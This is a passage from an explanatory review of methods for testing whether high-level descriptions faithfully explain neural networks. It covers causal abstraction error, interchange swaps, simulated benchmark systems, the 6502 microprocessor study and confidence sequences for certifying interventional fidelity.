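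How badly a description fails also depends on which new inputs we choose. When neither pair matches, the earlier hand-built network differs from the pairs algorithm if one pair's difference is more than 199 times the other's. The table shows how often this happens for two ways of drawing the differences at random.

| How we draw the two differences | Cases where the algorithm mispredicts the network |
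|---|---|
| Evenly between 0 and 1 | 0.5% |
| Evenly across powers of ten, from 0.001 to 1,000 | 38% |

The algorithm explains this network well within its range of validity, although someone who tested only the inputs in the second row might conclude that it was spurious. A description that fails on new inputs can still be right about the original ones.

Some rival descriptions will agree on every new input. In the network that refuses harmful requests, units A and B might switch on together for every request anyone sends. "The network refuses when A is on" and "the network refuses when B is on" would then generalise equally well, and only an intervention that separates the units could show that both are incomplete. The smallest networks that Méloux and colleagues studied have only four distinct inputs, ignoring noise, so there are almost no new inputs on which to test generalisation.

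Méloux and colleagues found that more than one explanation remained even when they chose the simplest or sparsest. They also ask whether having one extra unit is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation.

### Comparing networks before explaining them

If many descriptions fit one network, researchers could ask the more modest question of whether two networks work in the same way, whatever that way is. Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a test for this in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour, then check how often a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more closely than those of the other network. The score is 1 if this happens half the time, which means the networks are indistinguishable, and 0 if it always happens.

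They tried this on networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01. The test therefore detected a broad difference in method between networks that almost always gave the same answers.

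In comparisons of language models on the task with two names, the average score was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but only 0.13 between the two families. This agrees with earlier research that found different circuits in the two families.

The agreement is less independent than it looks. To make variants of the language models, Sun and Toneva changed components that earlier research had placed outside the circuit. If a model has several adequate circuits, the choice of circuit determines which variants they make and could affect the score. The experiment with lists avoids this problem because Sun and Toneva built those networks themselves.

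### Stating what a causal claim assumes

A successful intervention supports a claim about a mechanism only under certain assumptions. When researchers patch a component and the output changes, for example, they assume that the patch didn't activate a normally dormant pathway. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, call these *identification assumptions*, a term from economics, where researchers routinely state the conditions under which their data support a causal conclusion.

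They examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section setting out such assumptions, though six discussed some of them. Five treated a good score on a test, such as the effect of an ablation, as enough support for a causal claim, and three more did so in part. Only two clearly distinguished the score from the claim, and both were mainly about the failures of existing methods.

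Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. They report the same pattern in a further 30 papers, but the two people who classified these saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. Abstracts rarely list assumptions, even when the full paper has a section on them. The classifiers also often disagreed about whether an abstract disclosed any assumptions. The larger audit is therefore weak evidence, but the recommendation doesn't depend on it. Researchers who make a causal claim can state the assumptions it depends on, test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if that assumption were false.

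### When is it harmless to have several descriptions?

A pragmatist can accept several descriptions of a network if each works for its purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this position but adds that researchers should report the whole set of descriptions that fit, not just the one their method found. The full set matters because the choice between descriptions is harmless only for questions on which they agree. For the network with units A and B, the descriptions agree on when the network will refuse but not on how to prevent a refusal.

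The problem is more serious for realists. If a network has one true mechanism and the available tests accept thousands of incompatible ones, passing the tests is poor evidence of having found it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who think each network has one idealised explanation of its behaviour, would need further criteria to identify it. A realist can reply that the tests are too weak and the mechanism is still determinate. In the network that refuses requests, for example, a better experiment shows that both units matter. This reply works only when someone can think of the better experiment, which is much harder in a large network.

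Physicists often use more than one coarse description of a system. In the Ising chain with a coupling of K = 1, we can remove every second spin, which gives a chain with a coupling of 0.66, or two spins out of every three, which gives a coupling of 0.47. Both chains give the same correlation as the full chain, 0.195, between spins six places apart in the original chain. Méloux and colleagues mention another example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities and make the same predictions.

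We don't have to choose between the two shorter chains, because we can calculate both from the original and know that they agree wherever both apply. Two circuits in the same network, however, can conflict. If one includes a unit that the other leaves out as irrelevant, they imply different results when that unit is deleted from the full network, and anyone who has the weights can run that test.

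## Do tests of faithfulness work when the right answer is known?

Researchers rarely know the correct description of a trained network, so when a description passes a test, they can't tell whether the description is right or the test is too easy. They can learn more by trying the same tests on a system that somebody designed and fully understands.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) analyses the activity of a simulated MOS 6502 processor as neuroscientists analyse a brain's. The Apple I used this chip, and the Atari games console used a nearly identical version. Another team had photographed the chip and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, or electrical switches, connect. Jonas and Kording simulated it starting up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

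Engineers already have a very good coarse description of this chip. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, often by using an arithmetic unit to change the numbers in a few small stores called registers. This description ignores nearly everything about individual transistors. Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether neuroscience's methods would lead anyone to this description.

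### Treating a chip as a brain

| Method | Result | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Group transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | The chip has only one physical type |
| Disable one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | They do general jobs, such as part of an addition |
| Compare activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn | A few strongly "tuned" transistors | The examples they show have no direct role in setting brightness |
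| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms that resemble brain waves | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Check whether one region's past helps to predict another's future | Several correct links between regions | In *Pitfall*, it misses a link that exists |
| Reduce all activity to six components | Components that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals are real but explain little about how the chip processes information |

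Disabling a transistor can correctly identify it as a cause without showing what it does, even though we might expect an intervention to do better than purely observational methods. About 1,560 transistors were necessary for all three games, and about as many were necessary for none. A researcher could easily call the 186 that were necessary for only one game "*Donkey Kong* transistors" or "*Space Invaders* transistors". But suppose only one game happens to subtract while it starts up. Disabling part of the subtraction circuit would then stop only that game, although the circuit has nothing to do with games.

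Jonas and Kording answer the obvious defence of these methods, that a brain isn't a processor, by arguing that many of the differences should make the chip easier to analyse. It is smaller, has one kind of part and behaves the same way every time. They accept that the two differ greatly and that we should be cautious about generalising. They also defend some of the methods, noting that the wiring diagram made the simulation possible and that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation.

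The study is limited as evidence about tests of faithfulness because Jonas and Kording used the methods to search for a description, not to check one already proposed. They say they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contained them. Their judgement that the results fell short is convincing, but it doesn't show which tests would have accepted the engineers' description and rejected a wrong one.

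### Ten systems with agreed explanations

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, tested measures of faithfulness on ten simulated systems for which experts agree on a good high-level description. They wrote out the map between each system and its description, then deliberately broke the description, the map or the system. A good measure should give a low error to the sound version and a high error to the broken one.

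| System | Low level | High level | One way they broke it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas | 128 interacting particles | Ideal gas law or van der Waals equation | Wrong power of temperature |
| Predators and prey | Individual animals | Equations for two populations | Prey breed 1.5 times too fast |
| Heat along a line | 1,000 randomly moving particles | Heat equation | No spreading of heat |
| Heat across a surface | Vibrating lattice | Heat equation | Heat spreads ten times too fast |
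| Ising model | Simulated atoms with spins | Spins on a rigid grid | Coupling doubled |
| Transformer | Activations | Program that ranks numbers | Ranks reversed |
| Fly genes | Gene activity in six cells | One gene switches on another next door | Rule reversed |
| Logic circuit | Wires | Addition of small numbers | One logical operation replaced by another |
| Transistor circuit | Voltages | True-or-false logic | One logical operation replaced by another |
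| MOS 6502 | Transistors | Logic gates or instructions | One bit stuck at 0 |

The two levels in some of these pairs differ less than they seem to. The atoms in the Ising system can vibrate, but the experimenters switched the vibration off, so both levels simulate spins on the same rigid grid. For the processor, they compared only the contents of its registers at each level, so the test didn't require anyone to work out which transistors make up a register, which Jonas and Kording found hard.

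The experimenters tried over thirty measures on these systems. *Observational* measures compare outputs, for instance by their average squared difference. *Functional* measures compare how the outputs respond to changes in the inputs. *Information-theoretic and representational* measures include the accuracy of probes. *Causal* measures use interventions on both levels. After scaling the scores, the experimenters wanted sound descriptions to score at most 0.10 and broken ones at least 0.15. Causal abstraction measures were best at separating sound descriptions from broken ones. They could also be calculated for nearly every system, while many other measures applied to only a few.

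### The Causal Abstraction Error

The measure that Méloux and colleagues recommend is their own, the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE). It is the average distance between the two results that the condition for causal abstraction requires to be equal:

CAE = average over interventions i of D(Run(H with ω(i)), τ(Run(L with i)))

As before, L is the low-level system, H is the high-level description, τ translates states, and ω translates interventions. D measures the distance between the results from L and H, for example 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. An error of zero means the results matched for every intervention tried. The interventions can change several variables at once, which helps expose interactions between those variables.

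The CAE differs from interchange intervention accuracy, the score based on swaps between runs, in three ways. It can set a variable to values that no ordinary run produces, it can compare intermediate variables as well as the final output, and it disturbs the low-level variables that the description leaves out. The description implies that those variables have no effect, so ω translates a disturbance of them into doing nothing, and any change in the result counts as an error.

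### Six descriptions that are wrong in subtle ways

Méloux and colleagues compared the measures more closely by building six small systems with faulty descriptions that ordinary observation can't expose. A fault counts as caught by a measure if the measure's scores over 100 runs differed significantly between the sound and faulty versions. In the table, x is the input, m is a middle step and y is the output.

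| What actually happens | Faulty description | Interchange accuracy | CAE without disturbing omitted variables | Full CAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted food supply affects the final number of prey | Only the starting populations matter | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An omitted pair of variables can switch on the output | Only m affects the output | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| m = 2x, y = m + 3 | m = 3x, y = ⅔m + 3 | Missed | Caught | Caught |
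| m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| y is 1 if m is at least 2; m is normally only 0 or 2 | y is 1 if m is at least 1 | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| m = 2x + 1, y = 1.5m + 0.5 | m = 2x + 1, y = 3x + 2 | Missed | Caught | Caught |

None of the observational, functional or information-theoretic measures did consistently well. We should expect this, because a faulty description can give exactly the right output for every x, as it does in the three rows with equations for both steps.

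The third row shows how a swap can miss a wrong middle step. Suppose the base run has x = 1 and the source run has x = 2. In the real system, m is 4 in the source run, so swapping it into the base run gives y = 7. In the faulty description, m is 6 in the source run, and swapping it in gives ⅔ × 6 + 3, which is also 7 because the second mistake cancels the first. The CAE can set m to 6 at both levels, which gives 9 in the real system and 7 in the description.

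For the last two rows, the results that Méloux and colleagues report for swaps are the opposite of what one would expect. In the last row, copying m from a run with x = 1 into a run with x = 0 raises the real output from 2 to 5, while the faulty description still predicts 2, so a swap should catch the fault. In the row above, swaps between ordinary runs only set m to 0 or 2, where the two rules agree, so they should miss the fault. Swaps would catch two of the six faults either way, but which two may depend on how the experimenters programmed the swaps. The result is good evidence that swaps are not enough, but weaker evidence about which faults they miss.

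Faulty descriptions were also easier to catch in these experiments than they would be in practice. The experimenters could compare each faulty description with a sound one, but someone studying a trained network usually has only one description and has to decide whether its score is low enough.

### The XOR leak

The second row is the clearest argument for disturbing omitted variables. According to the description, an input X sets a middle variable M, which sets the output Y. All three are 0 or 1, and each simply copies the one before. The low-level system also contains two variables, a and b, that the description leaves out. In the sound version they aren't connected to Y. In the faulty version,

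Y = M OR (a XOR b)

where "a XOR b" is 1 if exactly one of a and b is 1. Normally both are 0, so Y equals M and the description is right about every ordinary run. Every swap of M between ordinary runs also gives the predicted answer, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

The leak appears only when someone changes a and b:

| a | b | Y when X = 0 | Y when X = 1 | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
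| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 |
| 0 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0, then 1 |
| 1 | 0 | **1** | 1 | 0, then 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, then 1 |

Ablating a and b by setting them to zero would reveal nothing because they are zero already, and neither would setting both to 1, because their effects cancel. If we choose X, a and b independently and at random, two of the eight equally likely combinations give the wrong answer. After 11 tests, we would have more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, because 0.75¹¹ is about 0.04.

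In the earlier three-unit network, a unit that was always zero could take over the answer during a swap, which made a bad description look good. Here, the dormant unit instead makes a description that fits every ordinary run look bad. Defenders of the description could fairly object that if a and b never change in normal use, it correctly describes what the system normally does. Its claim that a and b *have no effect*, which the full CAE tests, is false, but its weaker claim that they *play no part in ordinary runs* is true. Someone predicting an attack or the effect of further training probably needs the stronger claim, but someone explaining past outputs may not.

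The size of the disturbance matters for the same reason. Large enough random noise in the thousands of directions that a feature description leaves out would almost certainly change a language model's output. A researcher who counted every such change as an error would reject nearly every short description, much as the unlimited adversarial search did with pieces of weights. The description's range of validity therefore has to include a limit on the size of the disturbance.

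Researchers must also decide which omitted variables to disturb. In the earlier network that compares pairs of objects, the algorithm omits the second hidden layer, which carries information from the first layer to the answer. Filling that layer with noise would change the answer even though the algorithm is an exact abstraction. Méloux and colleagues deal with such cases by declaring some variables "internal" and not disturbing them. This is reasonable for a circuit whose design we know, but in a trained network a researcher could protect a bad description by declaring an inconvenient variable internal.

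The benchmark provides little evidence about this part of the measure. At most two of the ten main systems, the fly genes and the logic circuit, have omitted variables to disturb, and the appendices disagree about whether the logic circuit has any. For the other systems, the CAE is the same with and without the extra test, apart from sampling noise. The evidence for disturbing omitted variables therefore comes mainly from the first two small experiments. Those are persuasive because we can see exactly why the other measures fail, but they don't show how well the test works in a large system.

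### Scoring the gas law

The simulated gas provides the best example of a measure that distinguishes a harmless falsehood from a harmful one. The ideal gas law is false of the simulated particles at any density, because they always attract and repel one another, but a useful measure should give the law a low error when the gas is thin and a high error when it is dense.

The test works in this case. At a density of 0.05 particles per unit of volume, where the unit of length is roughly a particle's diameter, the ideal gas law had a CAE of 0.023 for predicting pressure from volume and temperature. Its CAE rose steadily with density and reached about 1 above a density of 0.45. The van der Waals equation, which corrects for the particles' size and attraction, kept its CAE below 0.05 up to much higher densities before it also failed.

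Temperature had a similar effect. Both laws had errors of about 0.8 in cold gas, where particles cluster. The ideal gas law did best near the *Boyle temperature*, at which the effects of attraction and repulsion cancel. Theory predicts this, because B, the first correction in the virial expansion, is zero at that temperature. When the experimenters changed the law to make pressure proportional to a power of temperature, the error was lowest at the correct power, 1, and increased on either side of it.

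So researchers can find a description's range of validity by measuring the CAE separately under different conditions. A single average over all densities would hide the difference. The measure is also less precise for the gas than for most of the systems. Méloux and colleagues describe the van der Waals equation as slightly more faithful in most conditions in thin gas, but in their figures it scored better only for predicting pressure. The ideal gas law scored better for predicting volume (0.040 against 0.052) and temperature (0.028 against 0.044). Each evaluation used only ten samples, so neither of these differences means much.

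### The cost of finding rare errors

For most systems, about 30 interventions were enough to tell a broken description from a sound one. But most of the broken descriptions were wrong much of the time. To see what happens when errors are rare, Méloux and colleagues used Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Their program ranks each number in a list by counting how many of the others are smaller. The faulty description is wrong only when the first number is the smallest, when it gives that number the highest rank instead of the lowest.

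In a list of length ℓ, the first number is the smallest with probability 1/ℓ. The number of interventions needed to detect the fault grew in proportion to ℓ, as this predicts. A larger network made the fault harder to find only by making it rarer, though each test of it would take more computing.

If a description is wrong on a fraction p of tests, the chance that n independent tests show no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, this has to be 0.05 or less, so n must be at least about 3/p.

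| Fraction of tests on which the description is wrong | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one error |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 29,956 |

If we find no errors in 3,000 tests, we can be reasonably confident that the description is wrong on fewer than about 1 in 1,000 tests of that kind, but it could still be wrong on some of them.

Rare errors are also easy to miss in practice. The CAE is an average, so a description that is completely wrong on 5% of tests can score 0.05, well under the benchmark's limit of 0.10 for a sound description. Using the largest error instead would avoid this, but only if the researcher tests a case where the description fails.

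Descriptions of trained networks are also rarely perfect, even when they are basically right. Suppose a good description disagrees with the network on 2% of tests for harmless reasons, and a serious fault raises this to 2.1%. A single disagreement would no longer reveal the fault. Even if we knew the 2% exactly, we would need about 78,000 tests to detect the extra 0.1 percentage points at two standard errors. The 3,000 tests in the table are enough only if the description is otherwise perfect, or if we can recognise serious errors when we see them.

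### What the benchmark leaves out

Méloux and colleagues concede that a contrived map can still pass their test, because the CAE takes the map between levels as given and so doesn't solve the problem of unrestricted maps. They offer three partial protections: each low-level variable can belong to only one high-level variable, omitted variables can be disturbed, and several variables can be changed at once. They also say that measuring consistency can't show which of several valid descriptions is the best explanation.

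Another limit they acknowledge is that all the high-level descriptions are deterministic, so each intervention has one predicted result. Many descriptions of language models would be easier to state as probabilities, for example "this feature makes a refusal more likely". Their software can compare probability distributions, but the benchmark doesn't test how well this works for probabilistic high-level descriptions. The choice of systems and faults is also open to dispute, and they suggest that others contribute new ones.

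The benchmark is limited because none of its ten systems is a trained network. The only neural network is the transformer that Tracr compiled from the ranking program. Its designers knew where each quantity would be stored, and the map can read the ranks off directly. Training doesn't guarantee where quantities will be stored, so the researcher usually has to search for the map before testing it. The benchmark therefore provides much stronger evidence that a measure is inadequate than that it is adequate. A measure that fails on a three-variable system is unlikely to be reliable for a language model, but success on that system isn't enough to show that it would be.

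### Guarantees for interventional tests

Even a good measure gives only an estimate when researchers calculate it from a sample of interventions. They often check the results as they come in and may stop once the score is high enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval assumes that they fixed the number of tests beforehand. Checking repeatedly gives them many chances to stop when the score is high by chance.

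*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a remedy. A researcher first states which inputs and interventions the claim covers and how to score each test from 0 to 1. The method then gives a *confidence sequence*, a range for the true average score that is updated after every test. With 95% probability, the range contains the true average after every update, so the researcher can stop testing at any time.

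The more efficient version works like a series of bets. Suppose a sceptic claims that a description agrees with the network on only 90% of tests. We start with £1 and bet on agreement at odds that would be fair if the sceptic were right. At the largest stake the method allows, each agreement multiplies our money by 1.05 and each disagreement by 0.55. If the sceptic is right, the chance that we *ever* reach £20 is at most 1 in 20, so reaching £20 is good evidence against the sceptic, however often we check our winnings.

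If every test agrees, we reach the threshold after 62 tests, since 1.05⁶² is about 20.6. This is close to the 64 that Asiaee needed when the "description" was the complete network and so could never disagree. If we had fixed the number of tests in advance, 29 agreements in a row would have been enough, so being able to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of tests needed here. A simpler confidence sequence, which doesn't account for how much the scores vary, needed 889 tests.

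The main experiments used a network that recognises handwritten digits. Asiaee reduced one of its layers from 512 units to 256 in several ways, then tested whether each reduced version matched the original when unit values were swapped between two images. Each remaining unit had a fixed chance of being swapped.

| How the layer was shortened | Agreement, 10% chance of a swap | Tests to certify at least 90% | Agreement, 50% chance of a swap |
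|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that vary least | 99.0% | 64 | 68.9% |
| Merging units | 98.4% | 93 | 55.9% |
| Removing units at random | 95.4% | 249 | 52.1% |

All three short versions pass easily with mild swaps, but none comes close to 90% with severe ones. The certificate is valid only for the interventions the researcher named, and a reader who sees just "certified at 90%" could badly misunderstand it. We also can't conclude that the severe test is better, because exchanging half the units between a 3 and an 8 probably puts the layer in a state that no image produces, and the disagreement may have little to do with how the network recognises digits.

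Asiaee also tested circuits in GPT-2 Small on the earlier task with two names. Each test copied a circuit's activations from a normal run into a run on an altered sentence, and the score was the share of the model's normal preference for the right name that this restored. A circuit of 3 attention heads recovered 96.4% and one of 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both were certified to recover at least 95%, after 840 and 357 tests respectively. The certificates establish that either circuit restores most of the behaviour, but not whether the extra heads matter when the whole model is running.

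The method lets researchers test suspected failures more often without biasing the estimated failure rate. Suppose a description fails on 0.1% of interventions, and a researcher correctly guesses which kind. If they drew 30% of their tests from that kind and the rest as usual, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a failure within 9 tests, instead of about 3,000. Each failure would be given a weight of about 0.0033, so the estimated failure rate would still average 0.1%.

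This reduces the number of tests needed only if the researcher already knows roughly where the failures are. In Asiaee's comparison, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 tests to show that a poor description fell below 70%, against 88 for ordinary random sampling. To certify a description that was barely good enough, it needed 3,800 tests against 1,217. These medians come from only five runs each, but they don't suggest that automatic searching can find rare errors with few tests.

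Asiaee says that the method certifies an estimate but can't establish that the researcher chose the right measure or interventions. In the XOR leak, for example, every test agrees if a researcher swaps only M between ordinary runs, so the method would certify at least 90% agreement after about 64 tests. More tests of the same kind would raise the certified figure towards 100%, but none of them would change a or b.
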